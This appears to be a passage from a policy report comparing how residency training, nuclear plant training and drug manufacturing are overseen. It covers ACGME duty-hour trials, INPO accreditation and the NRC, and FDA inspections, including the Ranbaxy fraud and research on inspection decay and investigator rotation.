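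The iCOMPARE trial did much the same with 63 internal medicine programs in 2015–16. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber et al., 2019) compared 30-day death rates before and during the trial. The rate went from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programs and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in the standard ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the flexible rules if they could rule out a change in the death rate one percentage point worse than under the standard rules. The flexible rules narrowly met that test, with an upper limit of 0.93 points. The trial therefore makes a large harm unlikely, but it does not rule out as many as nine extra deaths per thousand patients.

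Misreported hours could also have affected both trials. If residents under the standard rules stayed past their limits without reporting it, the two groups worked more similar shifts than the researchers intended, which would make the similar results less surprising.

Both trials tested whether one rule was worth having. They did not test accreditation itself, since every program in both groups remained accredited. Accreditors still rarely run such tests, and most standards in other fields rest on experts' opinions about good practice. However, ACGME dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017, after the surgical results but two years before the internal medicine trial reported on deaths.

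Evidence from Singapore comes closer to testing accreditation itself, because ACGME's international arm began accrediting residencies there only in 2010. *The Positive Effects of Accreditation on Graduate Medical Education Programs in Singapore* (Holt et al., 2019) tracked 34 programs from 2011 to 2018, using eight questions from an annual survey of residents. Ratings rose on six, including one on working hours, but residents' overall opinion of their program did not improve significantly. The programs that started lowest gained most, as would be expected if accreditation helped the weakest programs or if low scores drifted back towards the average.

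Holt, too, worked at ACGME. The study's title claims more than its design can support. The survey data began after accreditation did, so there is no baseline from before accreditation. There is also no comparison group, and Singapore's residencies may have improved for other reasons over the seven years. The residents also knew that their accreditor would read their answers.

### The charge that the profession controls entry

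Since doctors need a residency, whoever controls residencies can influence how many doctors there are and how hospitals treat them. Critics say that the profession and the hospitals have used this power for their own benefit. The most serious legal challenge was *Jung v. AAMC*, a class action that residents filed in May 2002. It mainly targeted the Match, in which applicants and programs rank each other and a computer assigns each applicant to one program. The assignment is binding, so applicants cannot use one hospital's offer to bargain with another. The residents argued that the Match, together with the rules of ACGME and other bodies, kept their pay low and uniform.

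In February 2004 a federal judge dismissed several defendants but let the case continue against ACGME, the AAMC, the organization that runs the Match and several hospitals. The judge found that the residents had described a possible violation, which they still had to prove. Two months later Congress attached a clause to an unrelated pensions law that exempted residency matching from antitrust suits and barred plaintiffs from using the Match as evidence. The judge dismissed the case that August, so the court never decided whether ACGME's rules served patients more than hospitals.

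Representative Victoria Spartz reintroduced a bill to repeal the exemption in April 2025, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it in May. NRMP (2025), which runs the Match, replied that medical education bodies should not face "frivolous antitrust lawsuits" for taking part in the Match. AAIM (2025), an alliance of internal medicine educators, argued that repeal would not change the basic forces in the market. In its March 2026 report, the committee urged Congress to consider repeal but cited no change in the law.

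This argument is mostly about hiring, and the case against ACGME itself is weaker. A program does need ACGME's approval to open, and usually to add residents, so ACGME could restrict the supply of doctors. In 2025 there were 52,498 registered applicants for 43,237 positions. But Medicare also caps the number of residents it will fund at most hospitals, which would limit places even if ACGME approved every request. ACGME also does not seem to be keeping many new programs out. The number of accredited programs has grown from just over 12,000 to more than 14,000 since the study of site visits, partly because ACGME took over the accreditation of osteopathic programs.

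Better evidence would come from comparing the quality of the programs ACGME rejected with that of the programs it approved. House investigators asked for records on accreditation that was denied or removed, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Congressional antitrust investigation of medical residency accreditation and matching programs*. The summary of their findings in 2026 focuses on the Match, pay and hours, and gives no figures on refusals.

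ACGME argues in its defence that it is independent and that only specialists can keep their own specialty's standards up to date. Residents and members of the public sit on its committees and can raise objections, but the other doctors can easily outvote them. The 80-hour limit on residents' working week counts in ACGME's favour, because it deprived hospitals of a lot of cheap labour. But ACGME adopted the limit only after years of public concern about exhausted residents and patients' deaths, and hospitals have kept much of that labour wherever residents underreport their hours.

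### Federal pressure since 2025

The federal government recently showed that it can change a private accreditor's standards quickly when it wants to. *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in April 2025, directed officials to investigate ACGME and the body that accredits medical schools over diversity requirements that the administration considered unlawful discrimination. ACGME had expected institutions to have policies for recruiting and retaining people from groups underrepresented in medicine.

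Medicare made the stronger threat when its officials proposed to stop recognizing programs as approved if their accreditor used criteria that encouraged discrimination, including through diversity initiatives. The AAMC asked them to drop the proposal. In September 2025, before the rule was final, ACGME announced that it would end its diversity requirements and close the department responsible for them. Its statement, which Fox News obtained, cited the executive orders and the Medicare proposal. Medicare finalized the rule that November, and it took effect in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

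The government then regulated the hospitals directly rather than through the accreditor. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary from the agency that runs Medicare, describes a further rule under which a residency program counts as approved only if it does not discriminate or encourage discrimination. The rule took effect on October 1, 2026.

People disagree about whether the old requirements were unlawful, or good for patients. The order criticized college accreditors partly for ignoring results such as graduation rates, but its complaint about ACGME cited no results for residents or their patients. The government used its power over medical accreditation to remove a standard it objected to, without asking for better outcome tests in its place.

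*Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Education Department also finalized new rules for college accreditors at the end of October 2026, including standards on intellectual diversity and on how accreditors enforce civil rights law. The department formally recognizes the medical schools' accreditor but not ACGME, so Medicare's definition of an approved program remains the government's main leverage over residency training.

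## Nuclear plants whose training is accredited by an industry body

In American nuclear power, the accreditor belongs to the companies it judges even more directly than in medicine. Utilities that own nuclear plants founded and fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their chief executives make up its board, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still accepts INPO's accreditation as a way for a plant to meet the federal training rule.

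### From Three Mile Island to the 1993 rule

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) soon afterwards. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that obeying regulations was not enough and the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence".

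INPO's accrediting board first met in August 1983, when it accredited five training programs at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. By then, Congress had given the NRC 12 months to issue training regulations or guidance. NRC staff drafted a regulation in February 1984, and the industry fought it hard, according to *Training and Qualification*, the agency's own history of the rule. Industry groups argued that a rule would lead utilities to settle for the government's minimum. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, said it would "end the march to excellence". Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the industry was pressing for feeble standards on operators' experience, and wrote that it was "not yet capable of policing its members".

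In March 1985, the NRC compromised by publishing a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised no new training rules for two years if the industry kept its commitments. During this trial period, NRC staff accompanied INPO's teams, observed the accrediting board, and used their own criteria to audit training at eight utilities with accredited programs. The NRC also compared inspection reports and licensing exam results for accredited and unaccredited programs, which was no longer possible once every plant had accreditation.

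INPO worked quickly, accrediting 131 programs at 31 sites by early 1986. Its new president, Zack Pate, said that INPO would publicly name any utility that missed its deadlines. NRC staff concluded in 1987 that the industry was making progress, and the commissioners kept the arrangement.

The advocacy group Public Citizen went to court, and in April 1990 an appeals court ruled that Congress had demanded binding requirements rather than "nonmandatory suggestions". NRC staff then drafted a detailed rule, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it as "highly prescriptive". They told the staff to make the rule cover the same jobs as the industry's program and to rely on the industry's documents.

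The final rule came out in April 1993. It requires plants to use a method called the systems approach to training for nine kinds of worker, including electricians, mechanics, chemistry technicians and engineers. Accreditation is optional, but an accredited plant counts as complying with the rule.

This history meets part of Carpenter's test for capture. The NRC departed from Congress's instructions in the industry's favour, after heavy lobbying. But it had spent two years checking INPO's work before deciding to rely on it, which is more than ECSA did with South African employers.

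### The systems approach to training

The rule sets out how a plant must work out what its staff need to learn, but the plant decides the content. NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a guide for the agency's reviewers, divides the method into analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. One of its examples is a failure in the system that removes heat from a reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if the automatic controls fail, an operator has to adjust the flow of coolant by hand.

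The plant starts by analysing the operator's job. Workers, supervisors and training staff list every task and decide which need formal training, often by scoring each from 1 to 5 for difficulty, importance and frequency. An operator probably needs no formal lesson in reading a thermometer. Controlling the coolant by hand is rare but very important, so she would probably need initial training and regular refreshers. The staff then break the task into steps and work out what she has to know, such as which signals the flow controller receives.

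Next, the staff set objectives, each of which states an action, the conditions and a standard. In this case, the operator must control the flow by hand, with the plant shut down, and keep it within a set range while following the plant's procedure. The staff also design the test before anyone writes the lessons. A written question can show whether the operator knows how the controller works, but she has to use a simulator or something similar to show that she can control the flow.

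The staff then write lesson plans with enough detail for different instructors to teach the same thing. They teach the course and test each trainee individually.

Finally, they evaluate and revise the training. They look at pass rates and trainees' comments, and may check 6 to 12 months later whether trainees are using what they learned. If the plant replaces the flow controller, the staff recheck the analysis to see whether the task has changed. South Africa's signed promise did not require this kind of revision.

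The method is easy to audit because each step leaves a record. An inspector can follow one task from the original analysis to the latest test results and see where one step doesn't match the next. But she may not notice a task left off the list, and the guide warns that even experts find missing content hard to detect. Training is also sometimes the wrong remedy. The guide says that if operators keep mishandling the coolant flow, the plant should check for faulty equipment or a bad procedure before retraining them.

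### What happens when accreditation comes up for renewal

A plant renewing its accreditation first assesses its own training. For decades, INPO then sent a team to visit the plant. INPO changed this process in July 2023 to combine continuous monitoring of the plant with a readiness review before the accrediting board meets, according to NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023).

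The National Nuclear Accrediting Board has 16 to 24 members from the nuclear industry, universities and training departments in other industries. The NRC nominates some of them. Five members hear each case, and Gallier reports that three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. British Columbia's guide for engineering panels sets no such minimum. Accreditation lasts six years.

The board can also put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect in January 2026, sets out how the agency responds:

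| The board's decision | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Accredit or renew | Treat the program as approved, and inspect the training only if the plant's performance or a complaint gives a reason to |
| Probation | Read INPO's report, discuss it with the plant and decide whether the faults affect safety; if they don't, take no further action |
| Withdrawal | Ask the plant to explain how it still complies, and normally inspect; reconsider the scope and timing of inspections at least once a year until the board restores accreditation |

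INPO accredits training to a standard above the legal minimum, so a plant on probation has not necessarily broken the law. The board can therefore punish mediocre training without accusing a plant of endangering the public. But the public may never hear about the probation, because under the procedure the NRC's inspector records the review by stating that someone read the accreditation report, and the agency's older guidance told inspectors to leave out the program's status.

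The procedure also softened the NRC's response to a withdrawal. The earlier guidance called for an immediate inspection if the plant's training process had broken down or safety was at stake. Now the NRC lets the plant propose how it will comply and fits the inspection to that plan.

This change has had no effect so far, because the board has never withdrawn a program's accreditation. Plants on probation may always have fixed their problems in time, or the board may be reluctant to use its strongest penalty. One incident suggests some reluctance. NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) describes a 2003 meeting where, just before a plant's managers came in, board members asked INPO's staff what harm probation would do to the plant. The NRC raised this with INPO, since the answer should not affect the board's decision. Other NRC observers that year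 praised the board for asking probing questions and doubting glowing reports.

### The checks behind accreditation

A reactor operator also needs a personal licence from the NRC. She gets it by passing a written exam and an operating test on a simulator, and she has to requalify regularly. The licensing exam tests technical skill much better than anything an engineer in British Columbia takes outside her firm. It is less independent than a doctor's board exam, because plants can draft it themselves, subject to the NRC's approval.

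NRC inspectors have found faults in how plants run requalification exams. In 2003 they found that one plant had not chosen its exam topics systematically or at random. At another, a grading error let operators who had failed a written exam return to the reactor's controls. The NRC still inspects requalification, and did so more than 539 times in the year to May 2023.

In 2022 the NRC also dropped a separate test of generic fundamentals, the basic science behind running a reactor, according to an NRC summary of its annual meeting with INPO (Miller, 2023). A formal dissent by agency staff led the NRC to study whether applicants and operators still knew these topics (NRC, *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review*, 2024).

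Electricians and mechanics, unlike operators, take no NRC exam, so accreditation is the main outside check on their training until something goes wrong at the plant. The quality of the accreditation therefore matters more for them than for operators. The NRC judges that quality mainly by observing the accrediting board's meetings. Its staff attended six in 2003, and 19 of 20 between May 2022 and May 2023.

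INPO has no legal power over utilities, so it relies heavily on peer pressure. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains how this worked. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every utility had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. INPO's president showed the chief executives each other's ratings at a private meeting, so those with poor ratings had to sit there while their peers read them.

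Rees also thought INPO needed the NRC's backing. INPO had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to improve, but the company made major changes only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that INPO shared its plant evaluations with an insurer that utilities had set up to cover property damage and the cost of replacement power, but not with insurers that covered harm to the public. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

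### Evidence that it works

No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since the utilities founded INPO. Of 1,912 inspection findings from 2018 to 2022, NRC inspectors attributed only 35 to training, and all 35 were of very low safety significance.

These figures would be more convincing if the NRC routinely inspected training. In its report on 2003, the agency said that it monitors accreditation "in lieu of" inspecting whether plants follow the systems approach. It carried out no special inspections of training programs that year, yet it counted the small number of training problems as evidence that accreditation worked. Its inspections of operators' requalification are a real check, but they don't cover the electricians.

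The figures also depend on what inspectors classify as a training problem. If a technician who has taken the relevant course cuts the wrong cable, an inspector could reasonably blame either the training or the technician. Training accounted for 7.65 percent of the human performance problems that the NRC recorded in 1999, and less than 4 percent in 2003. But when the NRC counted training problems together with poor skills or work practices, the combined share was 20 percent in 2002 and 36 percent in 2003.

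It is even harder to tell how much INPO contributed to the general improvement in safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules, plants improved their equipment and operators gained experience. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare with. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That is some evidence in INPO's favour, but any such model depends on assumptions about what plants would have done without INPO.

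Accreditation also does little to distinguish better plants from worse ones, since all operating plants have it. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that 90 of 95 reactors were in the NRC's top performance category for 2025. An inspector looking for the weakest plants would learn more from probation decisions or INPO's confidential evaluations.

### Davis-Besse

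The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio deteriorated badly while it was part of this system. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The leak had gone on for years, and staff had seen rust and acid deposits, but managers had put off cleaning and inspecting the lid properly. Neither INPO nor the NRC made them do it in time.

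The failure at Davis-Besse was mainly one of management, so it is weak evidence against accrediting training. It is stronger evidence against relying on INPO's broader plant evaluations to catch a company that puts production ahead of safety. The NRC listed Davis-Besse among ten plants with unusually many training problems in 2003, but inspectors were examining the plant very closely after the discovery, so they were more likely to find problems there than elsewhere.

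The same plant, Davis-Besse, had exposed a weakness in the NRC's own methods in the 1980s. In 1981 the agency sent teams to examine management controls at ten plants, partly to judge how effective INPO was. It then cut these inspections to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations. One of the remaining teams visited Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984. The plant later had a series of equipment failures and operator errors that disabled its feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. GAO reports that the NRC's focus on management controls had not revealed this risk. The agency switched to inspecting safety equipment in detail and, when it found a fault, examining the management behind the equipment.

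### Confidential evaluations

Outsiders can't easily judge INPO's work because it keeps its evaluations confidential. INPO told GAO that publicity would make utilities less candid and more defensive, and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. This is plausible, since medical residents have a similar reason to keep quiet. NRC inspectors had to read the evaluations at the plant, but could not take them away or base regulatory action on them.

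But secrecy also made the NRC less open. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the agency decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. GAO recommended publishing such notices anyway. In 1993 Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group concluded that INPO had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. Public Citizen was a critic of nuclear power, and a plant can fall short of INPO's standard without breaking an NRC rule, so the mismatch does not prove the agency was negligent.

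INPO could announce which programs are on probation and why, while still keeping interviews and detailed evaluations secret to protect candour. Pate was willing to embarrass utilities publicly in 1985, when INPO needed to show the NRC that accreditation was serious.

### Reactor startups and the NRC's new guidance

Peer pressure works only on companies that care what other INPO members think, and some new reactor developers have not joined. In April 2026 Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program that belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. Oklo, another of the nine, hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors.

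The startups have some good reasons to wait to join INPO. It developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and a company that hasn't built its reactor has no operators to train. But a utility with a dozen reactors could lose far more from an accident at a startup than the startup could lose from an accident at the utility. The utilities therefore have more to gain from the startups joining than the startups do, and a voluntary industry body for AI developers could have the same problem.

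The NRC plans to reduce inspections at existing plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is a reasonable argument for inspecting INPO members less, if INPO's reviews are as good as Nieh believes, but it doesn't apply to new companies that don't join.

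In July 2026, TerraPower joined INPO as an operating member for the sodium-cooled reactor it is building in Kemmerer, Wyoming (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). It plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Joining INPO does not accredit a company's training, and according to the NRC's draft revision of its training guide, published the same month, INPO had not yet developed an accreditation program for advanced reactors. The NRC would have to approve such a program before relying on it.

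The draft also explains how NRC staff should conduct their own reviews of training programs, including those of companies that choose not to seek INPO accreditation. The staff would examine the whole program before approving it, and might inspect it periodically afterwards. They would check first that each required document exists, and then whether its content is sound. In the draft's example, a company passes the first check because its job analysis is on file, but fails the second because it wrongly recorded a task as needing no training.

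The staff may find new reactors harder to review than old ones because operators in a highly automated plant spend more time monitoring equipment and take fewer physical actions that an inspector can observe. The draft therefore asks companies to analyse what operators must understand as well as what they do, and advises against copying task lists from older designs.

If the NRC has enough people to review training directly, a company can't escape scrutiny by refusing to join INPO. But the agency has left most routine review of training to INPO for decades, so few of its staff may have recently examined a whole program. The NRC's training rule also applies only to reactors it licenses. The companies in the pilot program are seeking authorization from the Energy Department instead, and in January 2026 INPO had not yet decided what role it would play there.

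## Drug makers and their quality systems

American drug factories have no industry accreditor like INPO. The FDA inspects them itself, mostly by examining how each factory checks its own work. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) says routine inspections examine system-wide controls over materials, production, laboratories, equipment, packaging and quality. For most drugs, the company tests each batch and decides whether to sell it.

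Tests of the finished drug would miss many bad batches. Suppose one tablet in every thousand is contaminated. A laboratory that tests 30 tablets has a 97 percent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.999 to the power of 30). It can't test the whole batch because testing destroys the tablets. The regulator therefore needs some assurance that the factory makes every tablet in the same reliable way.

The FDA oversees drug makers' self-checking but doesn't accredit it in the strict sense, because it issues no certificate for a quality system and sets no fixed term for renewal. It places each inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the investigator found few faults or none. "Voluntary action indicated" leaves the company to correct the faults itself. "Official action indicated" means the faults are serious enough for the FDA to act, for example with a warning letter or a ban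 on imports. In 2019, 13 percent of inspections fell into this last class.

### One failed batch

Suppose an analyst tests a batch of blood pressure tablets and finds 84 percent of the strength on the label, when the lower limit is 90. What happens next depends first on her training, which should have taught her that she must keep the sample and report the result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires everyone who makes or handles a drug to have the education, training and experience for their own tasks. The rest of the rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires continuing training and enough qualified staff.

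When a drug sample fails a test, the analyst's supervisor looks for a laboratory error, such as a badly calibrated instrument. If there was one, FDA guidance lets the laboratory throw out the result. If none is found, a second analyst may retest the sample, but only as many times as the company's procedure already allows. Without that limit, a company could keep testing a bad batch until it passed. If the batch has a 20 percent chance of passing each test, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five. A federal judge rejected this kind of repeated testing in a 1993 case against Barr Laboratories.

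If the low result stands, the company investigates production and writes up its findings in a deviation record, a file on any departure from the approved procedure. In this case, the staff discover that a blender stopped halfway through mixing and that the operator restarted it without telling anyone.

The quality unit decides what to do with the batch. This department has to be independent enough to reject a batch that the production manager badly wants to ship. It must also consider whether the same fault affected other batches, including any that pharmacies have already received.

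The company still has to stop the fault from happening again. As in a nuclear plant, retraining the operator won't help if the equipment is to blame. If a worn sensor stopped the blender, the company should replace the sensor and check some months later that the blender has run normally since.

ICH Q10, an international guideline from 2008, adds a review by senior managers. They might learn that the same production line has had three stoppages in a year and decide to pay for a new blender, a purchase the quality unit usually can't make on its own. American regulators treat the guideline as advice, so a company can organize its system differently.

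An FDA investigator who opens this file a year later can follow the result from the analyst's notebook to the new sensor and judge whether each step made sense, even though the tablets will be long gone. The file would not exist if the analyst had written 94 instead of 84.

*FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA repeatedly cited weak oversight by quality units in a group of recent warning letters. The FDA sends such letters only to companies with serious problems, so they can't show how common this fault is among drug makers generally.

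### Europe's Qualified Person

European law bars a company from selling a batch until a Qualified Person certifies that the company made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the drug's approval. She needs a suitable science degree and, usually, two years of practical experience. Her name appears on the company's manufacturing licence, and the authorities can suspend her if she neglects her duties.

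An American quality unit also approves each batch, but its staff need no such personal standing with the regulator. The European arrangement gives one person a strong reason to refuse a doubtful batch, since she could lose her profession as well as her job. The reactor operator's licence creates a similar incentive. But the company usually employs her, and she can't watch every step, so she relies on records, audits and colleagues. A false record could mislead her as easily as it could mislead an inspector.

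The EU also normally requires importers to have every batch, not just a sample of batches, fully tested again in Europe if it comes from a country whose controls the EU does not formally recognize. This serves as a kind of check on the foreign factory's laboratory.

Neither check helps if the standard omits a hazard. In 2018 regulators found a probable carcinogen in valsartan, a blood pressure drug, and traced it to a Chinese ingredient supplier that had changed its manufacturing process years earlier. Qualified Persons had certified the European batches all that time, because the required tests did not include one for that chemical.

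It is hard to say how much the Qualified Person adds to safety. Europe and the United States also differ in prices, suppliers and inspections, so simply comparing their recalls would not settle the question.

### Ranbaxy's false records

Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic drugs around the world, kept false records even though it had laboratories, procedures and quality staff. In 2004 one of its managers, Dinesh Thakur, reviewed the company's data at his superior's request and found widespread fabrication. His superior took the findings to members of the board, who did not fix the problems, and both men eventually left. Thakur contacted the FDA in 2005.

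The FDA's routine inspections had not exposed the fraud. Once investigators had Thakur's account, they knew which plants and records to examine. They inspected the Paonta Sahib factory in early 2006, and in September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48 million under a law that rewards people who report fraud against the government.

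Drug companies keep samples of their products and test them at set intervals, often several months apart, to check that they will stay effective until the expiry date. Ranbaxy admitted in its guilty plea that it ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. It ran others on the same day or within a few days of each other, though they should have been months apart. The reported dates hid this, so a reader of the reports would have seen a normal series of tests.

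The company also admitted that consultants had told it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005. People inside and outside the company had therefore found serious problems, but its managers failed to act. A management review depends on managers who want to hear bad news. Braithwaite's proposal would have obliged a compliance director to report managers who didn't, whereas at Ranbaxy they were reported only because one former employee was willing to take a considerable risk.

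Better inspection could still catch some frauds of this kind. Laboratory instruments store the time of each test, so an investigator can compare the computer files with the written report. This takes longer than reading the report, and the investigator has to either suspect a problem or choose files at random.

### What happens between inspections

Most lapses in a drug factory probably involve no fraud, as when staff skip a step because nothing went wrong the last time. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, looked for this kind of slippage in the FDA's inspection records for drug plants around the world. They followed plants over time and related each inspection's result to the time since the previous one.

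They found that plants tended to follow quality routines less closely over time, that inspections halted this decline, and that plants varied a good deal. The Carlson School, where Siemsen worked, said an inspection renews attention to procedures, but that this attention then fades. Anand told the Illinois News Bureau that products become less consistent once people start skipping steps.

The study measured elapsed time on a logarithmic scale, so going from one year without an inspection to two counts as much as going from two years to four. This would make sense if plants slip fastest soon after investigators leave, but the researchers chose the scale, so it isn't evidence that plants do. The model also let the effect of time depend on the result of the previous inspection. *Erratum* corrected one of these estimates from −0.037 to 0.037. That estimate applies to plants whose last inspection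 had called for voluntary action, so it doesn't measure how fast the average plant decays.

The FDA doesn't pick plants for inspection at random, which complicates the result. If it waits longer to reinspect good plants, the study will understate decay, because the plants with the longest gaps between inspections were better to begin with. If it neglects plants that are hard to reach, the study could overstate decay. The rules also require "current" good practice, so a plant could get a worse inspection result even if it never changed its routines.

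*Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread* (2012), a university account of the same research, reports that a takeover by a healthier company, like an inspection, can restore good habits. Anand suggested that the buyer may bring a better corporate quality system. If so, the improvement comes from a parent company that can inspect whenever it likes and has money to spend on repairs.

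### When the same investigator returns

An inspection can renew a plant's discipline only if the investigator notices where it has slipped. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested how well inspections predicted recalls, using data on makers of medical devices rather than drugs. The data covered 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. The statistical model estimated how much each factor changed the chance of a recall at any given time, allowing for differences such as a plant's past recalls and number of products.

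Inspection results predicted recalls. The estimates in *Online Appendices A and B* imply that plants with a clean inspection had a recall rate between a quarter and a third lower than plants whose inspection called for official action. But when the same investigator kept returning to a plant, the results became unreliable predictors, and the risk of a recall rose regardless of the result.

| Investigator's visit to that plant | Inspections | Recall rate compared with a first visit |
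|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | |
| Second | 1,285 | 21 percent higher |
| Third | 171 | 57 percent higher |

The figure for third visits is based on far fewer inspections, so it is less certain. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball blamed complacency and recommended rotating investigators.

Evidence in the appendix makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the FDA sent familiar investigators back to troubled plants, rather than from complacency. A plant's recent recalls and previous inspection result did not noticeably affect whether the FDA sent the same investigator back, and the pattern also held among routine inspections alone.

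The extra risk appeared when the same investigator made consecutive visits to a plant, as happened in 73 percent of repeat visits. When somebody else had inspected the plant in between, a return visit was associated with a recall rate about 40 percent lower. The FDA may therefore be able to keep an investigator's knowledge of a plant by alternating two investigators, each of whom would see what the other had missed.

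Returning investigators were also no less likely to call for official action, though this estimate is imprecise. This is some evidence against the idea that they grew friendly with the plant and went easy on it. They may instead have looked in the same places each time, and the staff may have learned where they would look.

Recalls are an imperfect outcome test. A careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market, and only 80 of the 2,863 recalls were in the most serious class. For drugs, the alternatives are worse. AAM (2026), the trade association of generic drug makers, notes that the FDA says reports of side effects can't show how often those effects occur. AAM argues that the reports are therefore no basis for comparing the quality of products.

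General experience seems to help investigators detect violations, unlike familiarity with one plant. Jeffrey Macher's research on drug inspections, which Pharma Manufacturing reported in 2005, found that investigators were 7 percent more likely to detect violations after taking the FDA's basic drug course. Those who had done few drug inspections in the past year found fewer violations.

### Foreign plants and the shortage of investigators

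By September 2023, 58 percent of the plants registered to make drugs for the American market were abroad. The FDA usually inspects American plants without warning, but it has given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. GAO's Mary Denigan-Macauley told Congress that this notice gives plants time to correct problems, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Investigators have also relied on interpreters provided by the company, so the person translating a worker's account of a problem may be paid by the worker's employer.

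The FDA has practical reasons for giving notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), a presentation by an agency official, lists visas, travel arrangements and the need to have the right staff and records available.

In March 2022 the FDA began a trial in India and China to test what difference advance notice makes to inspections. It planned about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours or less. By May 2024 it had started 110 of the short-notice inspections and 32 of the long-notice ones. The early lessons were mostly practical. For example, one plant had gone out of business, and twice investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already there.

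The full comparison could be valuable, but its design has a flaw. For safety, two investigators carry out each short-notice inspection, whereas most foreign inspections have had only one. If the short-notice inspections find more faults, the second investigator may be part of the reason.

FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, although a year earlier its officials had expected the final evaluation to take several more years. The agency argued that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance notice, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This is a good reason to inspect foreign plants more, but it doesn't show what plants hide when they have notice. The agency made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced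 foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. AAM says that calls for more unannounced inspections rest on misunderstandings about the quality of generic drugs.

A surprise visit might not have exposed Ranbaxy, since its test reports were already false before anyone announced an inspection. Surprise visits work better against problems a plant can hide given a few weeks' notice, such as dirty equipment or missing paperwork.

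The FDA also has too few people. It made 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019. It made 90 in China, for 487 plants. At that rate, visits to a Chinese plant would average more than five years apart, which is a long time if routines decay as Anand and colleagues found.

From October 2021 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main pool and lost 105. Most of those who left took other jobs at the agency, often for the same pay and less travel. By May 2024, about 63 percent of investigators had been there for less than five years, and new investigators typically need two or three years before they can inspect a foreign plant alone. In June 2024, seven of the nine posts in China were empty, which left two investigators and made rotation difficult.

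By October 2025 the FDA had about 210 drug investigators, according to Sweeney. She told a meeting that the agency had not kept up routine inspections every two years because it concentrated on riskier plants. "At some point, we will come," she said, as reported by RAPS. Recent job cuts spared the investigators but removed some of the staff who arranged their foreign travel, according to FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026).

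FDA saves some effort by relying on other regulators' inspections. Its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* says that in fiscal 2025 the agency accepted 392 routine drug inspections by foreign authorities. None took place in India or China, where nearly 40 percent of the foreign plants are.

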